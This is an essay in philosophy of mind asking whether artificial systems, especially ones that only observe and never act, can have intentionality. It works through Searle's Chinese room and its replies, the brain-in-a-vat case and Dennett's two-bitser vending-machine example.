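# Intentionality in artificial systems, and whether a machine that only observes can represent the world

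## What it means for a state to be about something, and what it means only to observe

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief can be about Paris, and so can a guidebook, a film or a street map, but Paris itself is not about anything. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) introduce the idea with similar examples in *Intentionality* and explain the word as "aboutness". Philosophers have long disputed whether a machine can have this property. A narrower dispute concerns machines that take in data about the world but never act on the world. Some writers hold that the states of such a machine would not be about anything, however closely they matched the world.

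A state needs more than a connection with a thing to be about it. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a sock on Alan Turing's left foot and compare it with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". The sock has an owner and a history, but it doesn't represent anything. The sentence represents the world as being a certain way, so it is true if the world is that way and false if it isn't. In *Intentionality*, Speaks (2007) gives the example of the needle of a car's fuel gauge, which seems to be like the sentence because it is about the fuel in the tank and can be wrong.

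The word "intentionality" is easily confused with "intention". Its Latin root means to point or aim at, and the philosophical sense keeps only the pointing. Allen (2001) explains in *Intentionality* that "intentional" ordinarily means "on purpose", while philosophers apply it to any state that represents something. An intention to finish an article by Friday has intentionality because it is about a future action, but so do a belief about last Friday and a fear of spiders. A machine could therefore represent the weather without wanting or planning anything. Current writing on chatbots sometimes separates the two ideas. For example, the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers reference and agency separately and finds no strong evidence that language models have either in the way people attribute it to them.

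### An odd sort of relation

Being about something looks like a relation between a state and a thing, as sitting next to someone is a relation between two people. Dennett and Haugeland list three ways aboutness is peculiar.

First, what a state is about is part of what makes it that state. A belief that a frog is green can't switch to being about a house and remain the same belief, whereas a woman can change chairs and remain the same woman.

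Second, the object need not exist. Allen points out that nobody can ride a unicorn, but a person can want to. Dennett and Haugeland deny that the object is then an idea in the person's mind, because someone who wants a two-ton diamond already has the idea of one and still wants the diamond. The view also fails in ordinary cases, since a belief that London is crowded is about the city, not anyone's idea of it.

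Third, how one describes the object matters. If I sit next to Jones, and Jones is the Mad Strangler, then I sit next to the Mad Strangler, whatever I may think. But if I hope that Jones will marry my sister, it doesn't follow that I hope the Mad Strangler will.

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm tried to turn this last oddity into a test. He proposed that psychological phenomena are those we can describe only with sentences in which swapping two names for the same thing may turn a truth into a falsehood. But some sentences that have nothing to do with minds also behave this way. Allen gives an example from the logician W. V. Quine, dating from when there were nine planets: nine is necessarily greater than seven, but the number of planets is not necessarily greater than seven. The test also misses some cases of aboutness. Speaks notes that "The thick blue line on my map represents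 the St. Joseph River" reports such a case but stays true under every swap of names. Logicians call the property that Chisholm used "intensionality", with an s, which has caused a good deal of confusion.

The oddities are a problem for any quick account of how a machine's states could be about the world, including the obvious one, that a camera's state is about a cat because the cat caused it. A cause has to exist, and it has the same effects however it is described. Franz Brentano, the philosopher who revived the medieval notion of intentionality, made the point about existence in 1911. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* quotes him as wondering whether to call mental reference merely "quasi-relational".

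In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), Brentano claimed that intentionality distinguishes mental phenomena from physical ones, because every mental phenomenon has an object and no physical phenomenon does. Later philosophers often took him to be arguing that a mind could not be a physical thing. Crane shows in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence* that this interpretation reads a modern debate into the text. Brentano's "physical phenomena" were appearances such as colours and sounds, and by the "inexistence" of an object he meant its existence in the mental act, not its nonexistence.

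The modern version of the thesis is still the one that bears on machines, and Speaks divides it into two claims. The first, that all mental states have intentionality, is challenged by itches and pains, which don't obviously represent anything. The second, that only mental states have it, seems harder to defend, because maps and fuel gauges have it too. Its defenders reply that maps and gauges have it only because people give it to them.

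### Content, error and borrowed meaning

A state's object is different from its content. Content is what a state represents, or how it represents things as being. "Zeus" has content, which is why stories about him make sense, but it has no object. Two contents can share an object. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus, yet a person who doesn't know this can believe that Hesperus is shining without believing that Phosphorus is.

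A state with content can be about something and get it wrong. Someone can shout "fire" when there is none, but smoke can't be mistaken in this way, because it means fire only in the sense that there is no smoke without fire. One family of theories builds on the kind of meaning smoke has. It holds that a device carries information about a property when its state varies with that property by natural law, as the mercury in a thermometer varies with temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this leaves no room for error. If a state is about whatever it reliably goes with, then whatever triggers it is part of its content. A detector that responds to cats and also to small foxes at dusk would count as a flawless detector of cats-or-small-foxes-at-dusk.

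A state can also correlate with several things at once, so something has to determine which of them it is about. The state of a camera varies with the animal in front of it, with the light that the animal reflects and with the voltages in its own sensor. A map is about a place because people made it and use it to find their way around. This is derived intentionality, the aboutness that a thing has only because minds made it or use it to mean something. Original intentionality is aboutness that does not depend on being made or used in this way. John Searle calls it intrinsic intentionality. He is best known for the Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules and understands none of it.

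*Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) takes an illustration from Haugeland. A printed encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only as a device for its readers. Suppose someone loads the text into a computer and turns the index into a system that answers typed questions. The system is still a tool, the argument goes, even if a naive user might think another mind was replying, and any aboutness its answers have is a by-product of people's use of it. The same reasoning applies to a chess program. Some of its states represent the position on the board, and it has the goal of winning, but its makers supplied the goal and, on this view, its users supply the meaning.

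Dennett rightly says of this line of thought that "it is not really an argument". It moves from one artefact to the next, prompting the reader to call each "only a tool", but doesn't specify what an artefact would need to be more than a tool.

Haugeland (1981) argued in *Semantic engines* that, magical answers aside, original intentionality must depend on a system's structure and dispositions in relation to its environment. A book does not act on the claims printed in it, which is one reason to attribute them to its author. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them and revise them when the evidence went against it, so it would be hard to deny that they were its own. This is a good argument for robots, but a much weaker one for a question-answering computer. It leaves the status of a machine that only watches unclear, because nearly everything Haugeland lists is something the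 robot does.

Cappelen and Dever raise another objection to borrowed meaning. They imagine a neural network that engineers have trained to recognise stop signs and that blinks a red light when it finds one. A programmer then decides that the light will signal giraffes, without changing the code. If the light means only what the programmer intends, the device has become a very bad giraffe detector. Hardly anyone would accept that, which suggests that the light's meaning depends partly on how the network was trained. A defender of borrowed meaning can answer that the habits of users count for more than one programmer's whim, as they do with words. But in that case, meaning doesn't come only from whoever made the machine.

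Dennett responds by denying that anybody has original intentionality. He develops the case through a coin detector that its owners move from the United States to Panama, but he also gives a shorter example, a shopping list. The marks on the paper have derived intentionality. If the shopper memorises the list instead, Dennett claims, whatever stores the items in the brain has exactly the same status as the ink. Searle, Jerry Fodor and others think this is plainly false of human thought. They hold that there is a fact about what a person means whether or not anyone could discover it by interpretation.

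The disagreement continues in recent work on AI. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) keeps the distinction and counts a thermometer's reading as derived. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) rejects it for both brains and silicon. If Dennett is right, getting its meaning from elsewhere doesn't disqualify a machine, any more than getting its meaning from natural selection disqualifies a brain. If Searle is right, we still have to explain what brains have that machines lack, and acting on the world is one candidate.

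### Three ways of only observing

"It only observes" can mean at least three things, and a system may fit one description without fitting the others.

To say that a system only observes may mean that it is a passive learner, one that learns from data it did nothing to choose or produce. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that most machine learning works this way, on data that people have gathered and often labelled. Some human learning does too. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, cite infants, who take in a great deal of the world but can do little to change it. At six months they can tell apart the faces of monkeys as well as those of people, but by nine months they have specialised in human faces and lost this ability with monkeys.

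It may mean instead that the system's outputs never affect what it observes. A computer that prints rain forecasts has outputs, but they don't affect the rain, so it is a pure observer in the sense that matters here. A program that forecasts share prices is not a pure observer if traders read its forecasts, because its later data will partly reflect its earlier predictions. A camera that swivels towards movement is a harder case. It changes what it sees but not the scene itself, so it can be a pure observer of the scene even though it affects its own data.

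The extreme case is a system with no behaviour at all, such as a computer that keeps processing signals from a seismometer after someone has unplugged its screen and every other output. A human equivalent is hard to find. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* suggests that removing all activity from a human perceiver may be impossible without causing unconsciousness. But the paper's notion of activity is broad, and includes adjustments the brain makes to the strength of its own signals, guided by a policy. By that standard the computer might be active too, if it turned some inputs up and others down in a suitable way. Anyone who claims that perception requires activity needs to say whether shifting attention is enough or physical movement is required.

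How a system learned does not determine whether it only observes now. A language model is a passive learner while it learns to predict text written by other people, but the product that people use is seldom a pure observer. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) lists tools, external memory and "closed-loop action" among the components that shape the behaviour of current products, and a system that edits a file and then reads it back is observing something it has changed. Conversely, a robot that learned by handling things, and whose motors have since burned out, has no behaviour left but was never a passive learner.

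### Two questions about acting

Arguments that a machine must act to represent the world often conflate two questions. The first is whether acting is part of what representing is. If it is, a system that has never acted has no states about anything, however good its data. The second is whether a system has to act to learn an accurate representation. Experiments can provide direct evidence on the second question, but they can't do much to settle the first.

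*The Problem of Meaning* comes close to making action part of what it is to represent something. It objects that the information in a computer means something to the users but nothing to the computer. An artificial agent would need "sensorimotor autonomy", which involves sensing and moving under its own norms, before it could perceive a meaningful environment. The objection is not about accuracy, so more or better recordings would not answer it.

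The evidence mostly shows that acting helps a system learn. In an experiment from *Actively Obtaining Environmental Feedback for Autonomous Action Evaluation Without Predefined Measurements* (2026), an agent had to identify a causal factor in its environment. When it could make changes itself, it needed 2.95 queries on average and never more than 6. When it could only wait for factors to change at random, it still identified the factor, but it needed 5.29 queries on average and once took 16.

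*Learning to Think and Explore in 3D World* (2026) describes a harder limit. Let *K*(*h*) be the set of scenes that fit everything a system has seen so far, *h*. In a deterministic environment, each new view either leaves *K*(*h*) unchanged or removes scenes from it. Suppose that after one view, *K*(*h*) still includes some scenes with a cup behind a box and some without. Reasoning about that view can't settle whether the cup is there. The system can only guess the likelier answer, and its accuracy can't exceed the average success rate of such guesses. Moving to look behind the box removes this limit. But the limit comes from having one fixed view, not from passivity as such. If someone else carried the camera round the box, the film would rule out the same scenes. A passive system has no way to ensure that somebody films the useful side.

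Causal knowledge raises a similar issue. Dupoux and colleagues say that learning from observation scales well and discovers abstract structure, but struggles to tell correlation from causation. A barometer falls before a storm, and a system that has only watched barometers may not be able to tell whether pushing the needle down would bring rain. An intervention, such as pushing the needle, would show that it doesn't. Again, the learner need not intervene itself, provided that it sees someone else push the needle and can recognise the push as an intervention. Dupoux and colleagues also call learning from action notoriously inefficient, since even simple tasks can take a great many trials.

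Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), in *Generating meaning*, show how the question of whether a model is about the world gets mixed with the question of how accurate it is. They contrast the "passive" models of generative AI with those of living organisms, which have to control the sensory effects of their own actions. They argue that this control anchors an organism's model to the body and the world and lets the organism test it, which they consider essential to developing genuine understanding. Testing a model is a way of making it more accurate. Anchoring it sounds like what makes it a model of the world, and that needs a separate argument. A street map with half the bridges in the wrong place can be a bad map of Paris only if it is about Paris. Similarly, a passive learner's errors count against its accuracy but don't settle whether its states are about anything. Someone who thinks that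 acting is part of representing has to say that making no errors at all wouldn't settle it either.

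## Searle's Chinese room, with and without a robot body

Searle (1980) introduced the Chinese room in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, where he argued that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality. He thinks brains have something computers lack, and he argued that giving a computer a body with a camera and motors doesn't supply it. If he is right, a robot is no better placed to represent the world than a computer that only watches it.

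### The story program and the man in the room

Searle's target was a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, most people say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle objected to strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands the story and that its program explains how people understand it. He didn't object to weak AI, the use of such programs as tools for studying the mind.

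To test the claim, Searle imagines doing the computer's job himself. He is alone in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. They call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, but he doesn't know this. He follows the rules and hands back more symbols, which they call answers. Eventually, to a reader outside, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and not a word of the Chinese ones.

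Searle argues that he runs the program without understanding Chinese, so running it isn't enough for understanding the language. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. A better program would only give him a longer rule book. Searle says in a note that he is concerned with whether the machine has mental states at all, not with whether they are true.

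*The Chinese Room Argument*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Searle's aim as showing that digital computers cannot understand language or think, but his stated conclusion is only that nothing could think *solely* because it runs the right program. He says that a digital computer can think, because human beings think and, under some description, run any number of programs.

*Searle*, a set of class notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, gives the argument as numbered premises: (1) programs are formal, meaning they deal with symbols only by shape; (2) minds have contents; and (3) form by itself neither amounts to content nor guarantees it. It follows that programs neither amount to minds nor guarantee them. The notes support the third premise by pointing out that one formal system allows infinitely many interpretations. Judging by shape alone, the rules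 Searle follows could be about chess rather than restaurants. This is a good reason to think that form alone doesn't determine content, but it doesn't establish what would.

### Thermostats, beliefs and direction of fit

Searle asked whether the computer had intentionality, rather than intelligence or consciousness, because he wanted a line between things that have minds and things that don't. The computer scientist John McCarthy had written that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle replied that if the piece of metal on the wall has beliefs in the sense that people do, then so do the telephone and the light switch, and a theory of belief no longer explains anything about minds. He also thought the line had to lie in the systems themselves, because otherwise anyone could decide to treat a hurricane as mental. He admitted that he had no argument that thermostats lack beliefs,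 and took it as one of the facts from which the study of the mind begins.

Searle says a real belief would need propositional content, conditions of satisfaction and a direction of fit, terms he explains in his book *Intentionality* (1983). Believing that it is raining and wanting it to rain have the same content but different psychological modes. The content determines the conditions of satisfaction, which are how things must be for the state to succeed, and the mode determines the direction of fit. A belief has a mind-to-world direction because it is supposed to match the world as it already is, and it is at fault if it doesn't. A desire has a world-to-mind direction because the world has to come to match it. According to the University of Western Ontario course notes *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a belief succeeds if and only if it is true, a desire if what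 it represents comes about, and an intention if the person carries it out. A review of the book notes that some states have no direction of fit. Being glad that it rained, for example, presupposes that it rained.

Searle's scheme doesn't require a believer to do anything. The belief that it is raining has the same conditions of satisfaction whether or not the believer ever picks up an umbrella. A creature with beliefs but no intentions is at least conceivable, and Searle's terms apply to it easily.

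In the opening chapter of *Intentionality*, Searle says that some mental states, including some forms of nervousness, elation and undirected anxiety, don't have intentionality. This left him open to a good objection from Robert Wilensky, a computer scientist who commented on the 1980 paper. Suppose the man in the room follows a program that simulates undirected anxiety. It is as hard to believe that anything in the room is anxious as that anything there understands Chinese, yet this kind of anxiety isn't about anything. Searle agreed that he could have used pains or tickles, and said he had chosen intentionality because his opponents thought they were strongest there. But if the example works equally well for a state without intentionality, experience may be what seems to be missing from the room. The argument would then apply to intentionality only if intentionality depends on experience.

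### The systems reply

Critics at Berkeley replied to Searle that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man in the room doesn't. The system includes the man, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols.

Searle answers the systems reply by having the man memorise the rules and symbols, do the calculations in his head and work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, and he still understands no Chinese. A defender might say that he now contains two subsystems, one for each language. Searle replies that they are nothing alike, because in English the man knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while in Chinese he knows only which squiggle follows which. He thinks the only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with understanding is that it produces the right answers, and the example was meant to test whether right answers are enough. He adds that a stomach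 also takes things in, processes them and produces something, so the systems reply seems to imply that stomachs understand too.

The retort about stomachs is weak, because nobody knows a way to read a stomach's contents as sensible answers to questions about restaurants, except by making up the code afterwards. The memory argument is more serious, but it has a gap. Searle says that if the man doesn't understand, the system can't, because it is just a part of him. But a part of a person can do things that the person is unaware of doing. McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, compares the man to Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out to Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde knows no Chinese, but asking him can't show whether Jekyll does. McCarthy contends that Jekyll does, provided that the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

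Searle denied assuming that he would know if he had a second mind. He assumed only that nobody can understand Chinese without knowing what any of the words mean. That is surely true, but the man's ignorance of the words doesn't show that the second mind is ignorant of them too. Wilensky suggested replacing the man with a device that can only match shapes. The program would run as before, but there would be no person inside whose ignorance we might mistake for the system's.

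The size of the system also affects how the example strikes people. Searle found it absurd that a person who doesn't understand Chinese might understand it together with "bits of paper". Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett misquoted him as writing "a few slips of paper", and he accused them of fabricating the quotation. Dennett admitted the mistake in a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books but denied that it was deliberate. Both phrases suggest something small enough to fit on a desk, but a rule book that let someone pass for a native speaker would have to cover an enormous range of stories and questions. Few people have a reliable sense of what a system that large could do.

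### A camera and motors

According to the reply from Yale, a computer would surely understand if it were put inside a suitable robot. The robot would have a television camera, arms and legs, and the computer's program would make it walk about, hammer nails and eat. The symbols would then have some connection with hammers and hamburgers.

Searle imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols that reach him now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out work the motors, but he doesn't know this. The camera only gives him more symbols to process, and he matches them by shape exactly as before. He concludes that he has no thoughts about what the robot sees or does, and that the robot has none either.

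Searle also says that supporters of the robot reply, by adding causal relations with the outside world, tacitly concede that cognition isn't just a matter of manipulating symbols. Whether they do depends on what strong AI claims. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle defines strong AI as the view that having a program is all there is to having a mind. On that definition, anyone who gives the robot reply abandons strong AI. But Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, quotes another of Searle's definitions, on which the computer also needs "the right inputs and outputs". Searle's 1980 paper uses similar wording in one place. If the right inputs can include pictures of hamburgers, someone who believes in strong AI can give the robot reply without conceding anything.

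Searle's answer to the systems reply doesn't carry over to the robot. He argued that he could memorise the rule book, so that the whole system was inside him, and that if he still understood nothing, neither did the system. But the robot's camera, its motors and the links between particular symbols and particular objects would remain outside him. The point about infinitely many interpretations is also weaker here. Rules that might have been about chess are less likely to be if the symbols arrive only when hamburgers are present.

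Searle gives a different reason when he considers a more elaborate robot, which has a simulated brain and behaves just like a person. He grants that we would find it irresistible to attribute intentionality to this robot if we knew nothing more about it. Once we learned that a man inside was following rules for meaningless symbols, we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy", because we could explain its behaviour without attributing a mind to it. He says we do attribute intentionality to dogs and apes because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because they are made of much the same stuff as we are.

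This argument moves too quickly from an explanation being unnecessary to its being false. Suppose neuroscientists could explain every movement of a dog by the firing of its neurons. They could then predict that the dog would go to its bowl without mentioning hunger or any belief about food. Searle would still say that the dog had a belief about food, produced by its neurons. So the comparison between the dog and the robot depends on neurons being able to produce intentionality and the robot's machinery being unable to, which is the point at issue.

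### Can the right causes give a symbol meaning?

Fodor agreed with Searle that a program isn't sufficient, but he thought that the right causal links between symbols and things would be. Searle replied that even if egg foo yung causes its symbol to appear in the room, by whatever route, the man inside still can't tell what the symbol means. If he never learns its meaning, the link has added nothing, and if he does, the link matters only because it has produced an understanding in him, which is something beyond symbols and causes. Fodor answered that we haven't yet found the right kind of link. Searle responded that the right kind is any kind that produces intentional content, which is true but doesn't help either side's case.

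The example requires somebody inside the system to know what the symbol stands for, but Searle doesn't require this of brains. In his account of seeing a tree, light strikes his eyes and a series of neurons fires, producing a visual experience with a content, even though no neuron knows anything about trees.

Haugeland imagined a Chinese speaker whose neurons have a thin coating that stops them from setting one another off. A demon who knows only English stimulates each neuron just when it would have fired. Searle replied that her neurons still have the right powers and merely need some help, and that if the demon reproduces the right causes, he also reproduces the intentionality. Searle therefore allows that the woman might understand Chinese even though the demon in her head doesn't. The man in the robot might play the same role as the demon, so his ignorance of Chinese doesn't by itself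 show that the robot doesn't understand it.

The philosopher Margaret Boden objected to Searle's robot on similar grounds. Some brain cells detect edges in what we see, which is fairly clever work, but they do it mechanically and nobody expects them to understand anything. She held that full-blooded intentionality belongs to the person, not the brain. Dennett had said much the same in 1980, when he wrote that he understands English and his brain doesn't. Searle found this as implausible as saying that he digests pizza and his stomach doesn't. Both sides are appealing to how these claims sound, and it isn't clear that the disagreement matters much here, since even if brains do understand, a single worker inside one need not.

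Boden also denied that a running program is purely formal. On paper it is only a pattern, but in a machine each instruction makes something happen, and she thought that a modest kind of meaning could arise from these effects. Searle held that a program's formal properties can only bring about the program's next stage. Boden is right that a running machine is more than a pattern. But the parts of a washing machine also affect each other, and her point doesn't explain why a symbol inside a computer would be about a hamburger rather than about the next instruction. Her point does suggest that a machine with no outputs isn't entirely inert, because its states still have effects, though only on each other.

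In his 1980 commentary, Dennett tried another variation, asking whether Searle would understand Chinese if the robot were Searle's own body. Searle answered that Dennett hadn't described the case fully enough to tell. If one of the rules were to pass the salt whenever someone held up a certain sign, Searle would soon work out what the sign meant. He regarded this as a step towards learning Chinese, and so no threat to his argument. But the salt helps him only because he can see both it and the sign, and he could learn as much by watching his neighbour pass it. He also already has a mind and knows what salt is, so his learning a word this way doesn't show how a machine could come to have a mind.

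The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepts the Chinese room as an argument against computers that only manipulate symbols. He called their limitation the symbol grounding problem, now a standard term in debates about language models. He thinks the argument does not apply to a robot, because turning light into signals is not symbol manipulation. In *Harnad responds*, he imagines a robot that can do everything a person can do in the world. Like Haugeland's perfect robot, it would behave as we would predict from our interpretation of its symbols.

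Harnad is not sure that this gives the robot's symbols a meaning of their own. They may have only a stronger kind of borrowed meaning, and he thinks neither logic nor experiment can decide which. In his view, only a conscious thought has meaning of its own. His robot therefore supports only one point against Searle, that sensors and motors add something the original room didn't have.

If a machine receives pictures from a camera but never acts, things in the world affect its symbols, as they do in Harnad's robot. Unlike the robot, it takes no actions that we could compare with our interpretation of those symbols. This makes it harder for us to check what the symbols mean, but Harnad gives no argument that they therefore mean nothing.

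### What "causal powers" leaves out

Searle rejects programs and robot bodies as explanations of intentionality and treats it as a biological phenomenon, as likely to depend on its biochemistry as photosynthesis or lactation. He argues that anything that produces intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and calls this a trivial consequence of the fact that brains produce it. It is trivial because "equal" means only "enough to produce intentionality", so the claim doesn't identify which powers are needed.

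Searle's view doesn't restrict intentionality to neurons. He says that Martians with brains made of other materials might have it, and that experiments could show whether silicon can replace the damaged part of a brain. He is more confident about what lacks the right powers. Some critics proposed a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. In reply, Searle imagines a man who copies the firing by turning valves in a system of water pipes, where each connection stands for a synapse. He says that neither the man nor the plumbing understands Chinese, so the pattern of firing can't be what gives the brain its understanding. He later described his view that pipes lack the right powers as an empirical claim, but he had no experiment to support it.

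It is hard to see what the experiment would be. A chemist can recognise sugar without knowing how leaves make it, so she can check whether an artificial leaf works. We have no comparable way to recognise intentionality. We can't rely on behaviour, because Searle's room already behaves correctly, and our own experience tells each of us about only one brain.

Harnad asks how we can know which of the brain's powers are relevant. He suggests starting with those a machine would need to do everything a brain can do. Boden argues that protein seems better suited than silicon only because we already know that brains work. Before anyone understood photosynthesis, its mechanism wouldn't have looked suitable either.

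Searle admitted that he didn't know how the brain produces intentionality, and said that apparently nobody else did. He could still know that the brain produces it, just as people knew that willow bark relieved pain long before they knew why. But until they knew why, they couldn't say which other substances would relieve pain. Searle has the same problem when he wants to say whether water pipes and computers can produce intentionality.

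According to notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, Searle later came to think that strong AI was incoherent rather than false, because nothing is a symbol until somebody treats it as one. On this view, a computer whose states nobody treats as symbols is only a physical object. Saying that a robot runs a program then describes how we regard it and leaves open what the physical object can do. The Chinese room could still show that running a program doesn't guarantee intentionality, but not that any particular robot lacks it.

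### A brain in a vat

Searle thinks a body isn't sufficient for intentionality, but his 1980 paper doesn't settle whether he thinks one is necessary. He writes that our biological structure can produce perception, action and understanding "under certain conditions", but doesn't specify them.

In his 1983 book, Searle is much clearer that a body isn't necessary. Richard Rorty's review in the *London Review of Books* quotes a passage in which Searle says that relations between language and the world matter only through their impact on the brain. Searle argues that everything we use to represent the world must be inside the brain, so a brain in a vat could have any belief that a person has. He says that "each of us is precisely a brain in a vat", where the vat is the skull and messages arrive through the nervous system. He had already told his critics in 1980 that if he were a brain in a vat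 he could have exactly his present mental states, though most of them would be false or otherwise unsatisfied.

Hilary Putnam argued that a word can refer to a thing only if the two have a suitable causal connection, which seems to leave a brain in a vat unable to think about trees. *The Brain in a Vat Argument*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that Searle appears to accept this condition. He reconciles it with the brain in a vat by making the causal connection part of the experience's content. As Rorty explains, seeing a rabbit means having an experience with the content that there is a rabbit there and that the rabbit is causing this very experience. Someone on a distant duplicate of Earth, stroking an identical rabbit, has an experience of the same form about a different rabbit. The brain in the vat can have such an experience too, but no rabbit is causing it, so the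 experience has content but no object and is unsatisfied.

This account requires the rabbit to cause the experience, but requires no causal influence in the other direction. A brain with no muscles that received signals from a real camera in front of a real rabbit would meet this condition and, if Searle is right, would see the rabbit. Rorty wonders whether Searle can fairly include the cause within the experience, since philosophers after Hume had understood "experience" in a way that excludes causes. But rejecting that move while keeping Putnam's condition still provides no reason to require action.

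One part of the book might provide a reason to think that representing the world requires acting in it. Searle holds that intentional states work only against what he calls the Background, the skills, habits and practical know-how that don't themselves represent anything. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *speech acts and intentionality* adds that each state has its conditions of satisfaction only in relation to a vast network of others. Skills and habits seem to belong to a creature that moves about. But Searle describes them as *mental* capacities, and if everything we use to represent the world must be inside the brain, then so must these. People may well need to walk and handle things to acquire them, but that would make action important to learning, not part of representing itself. Rorty also points out that Searle allows for more primitive intentional states that need no Background.

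Haugeland proposed that a system's states have meaning of their own if its activity is rich enough. Searle answered that his car's engine is active in many rich ways but has no intentionality, while a human infant does rather little and has it. He would likewise say that reconnecting the unplugged seismometer computer's screen, or giving the computer legs, wouldn't make its states about earthquakes.

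## Dennett's coin detector moved from the United States to Panama

Unlike Searle, Daniel Dennett denies that even brains have original intentionality. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, he recalls learning how deep the disagreement went while discussing misrepresentation with Jerry Fodor, who he had assumed was on his side. Dennett suggested starting with a very simple case, a vending machine that accepts a fake coin. Fodor immediately replied that the case was irrelevant, because Searle was right that artefacts have only derived intentionality.

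### What the machine's state means

Dennett describes a soft-drink machine in the United States with a device that tells quarters from other objects. He calls the device a two-bitser, after an old slang term for a quarter. When somebody inserts a quarter, the device usually goes into a physical state, Q, and accepts the coin. But some metal slugs also put it into Q, and some genuine quarters don't. Slugs of one kind, K, might put it into Q as reliably as quarters do. The laws of physics would then give no reason to say that Q is about quarters and that accepting the slugs is a mistake. According to Dennett, only the shared purposes of the people who design, own and use the machine provide one.

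Now someone ships the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints made Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters. The coins had different designs but the same weight, thickness and diameter, so ordinary vending machines couldn't tell them apart. Without any adjustment, the two-bitser accepts quarter-balboas, US quarters and slugs of kind K in Panama, just as it would have in the United States. But accepting a quarter-balboa, which was an error in the United States, is now correct, and accepting a US quarter is now an error.

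The device's response to its first quarter-balboa is harder to interpret. Perhaps the device is still in state Q, which means "US quarter here", and has made a mistake. Or perhaps the same physical state now counts as a different one, QB, which means "quarter-balboa here", and the device is right. Examining the device wouldn't help, because it might be identical to one that the Panamanian government had ordered specially to detect quarter-balboas.

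Dennett, like the philosopher Ruth Millikan, holds that what the device's state means depends on what the device was selected for. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct, even if the new owners forgot to reset a counter left over from its use in the United States. If the machine reached Panama by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing. But someone might soon notice that it is useful and start using it, and from then on its state would mean "quarter-balboa here".

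People can select a device only for something it can do. The two-bitser can detect quarter-balboas, but Cappelen and Dever's stop-sign detector can't detect giraffes, whatever its programmer decides.

But selection doesn't always give a clear answer. Dennett admits that the franchise holder may be a fool, and that his choice is one more event in the machine's history that needs interpreting. Someone who sets out to make a pocket watch may produce a useless watch that is a superb paperweight. Dennett thinks it is usually better to ask what a thing is good at than what its maker had in mind. But the two-bitser is equally good at detecting both coins, so we also need facts about where it is and how people use it to determine its function.

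### Horses and schmorses

Fodor and Searle could accept all this about a vending machine, because they think talk of what its states mean is only a manner of speaking. They disagree with Dennett when he applies the same rules to people. He imagines a planet just like Earth except that it has schmorses instead of horses. Only a trained biologist with special equipment could tell the two animals apart, and the inhabitants call schmorses "horses". Someone moves a man called Jones from Earth to this planet, where he looks at a schmorse. He might falsely believe he is seeing a horse, or truly believe he is seeing a schmorse. The case is a variation on Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, where the liquid people call "water" has a different chemical composition from ours.

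Dennett says that anyone who can't help thinking that Jones must really have one belief or the other believes in original intentionality. He counts Fodor, Searle, Fred Dretske, Tyler Burge, Saul Kripke, Chisholm, Thomas Nagel, Karl Popper and John Eccles among these believers. His own camp includes Quine, Wilfrid Sellars, Millikan, Haugeland, Donald Davidson, Richard Rorty, Robert Stalnaker, Paul and Patricia Churchland and "almost everyone else in AI". Some believers in original intentionality, such as Burge, agree that moving a person to new surroundings can change what his thoughts are about, but they still think that his thoughts have a definite meaning in each place.

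Kripke expresses this camp's intuition when he asks whether he doesn't know directly what he means by "plus". If people are like two-bitsers, a thought's meaning could change without the thinker noticing. That is hard to accept, but Jones couldn't tell by examining his thoughts whether they were about horses or schmorses.

Dennett also imagines a tribe with a word, "glug", for an explosive gas they find in marshes. So far the gas has always been methane. A visitor shows them some acetylene, and they call it glug. This is a mistake if "glug" means methane, but not if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon, and nothing in their past behaviour favours either meaning. Dennett concludes that there is no fact about which they meant. This seems to me his best case, because it doesn't require a second Earth and most people's words are probably vague in similar ways.

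Dennett also imagines that you want to see the 25th century and can do so only by hibernating until 2401. You build a giant robot to carry your capsule. It has to find energy, avoid danger and form alliances with other robots, and since you are asleep, it has to make its own plans, some of which may harm you. If artefacts have only the aboutness they borrow from their makers, the robot borrows all of its own from you. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes living things as survival machines for their genes, and Dennett argues that by the same reasoning we borrow our aboutness from natural selection.

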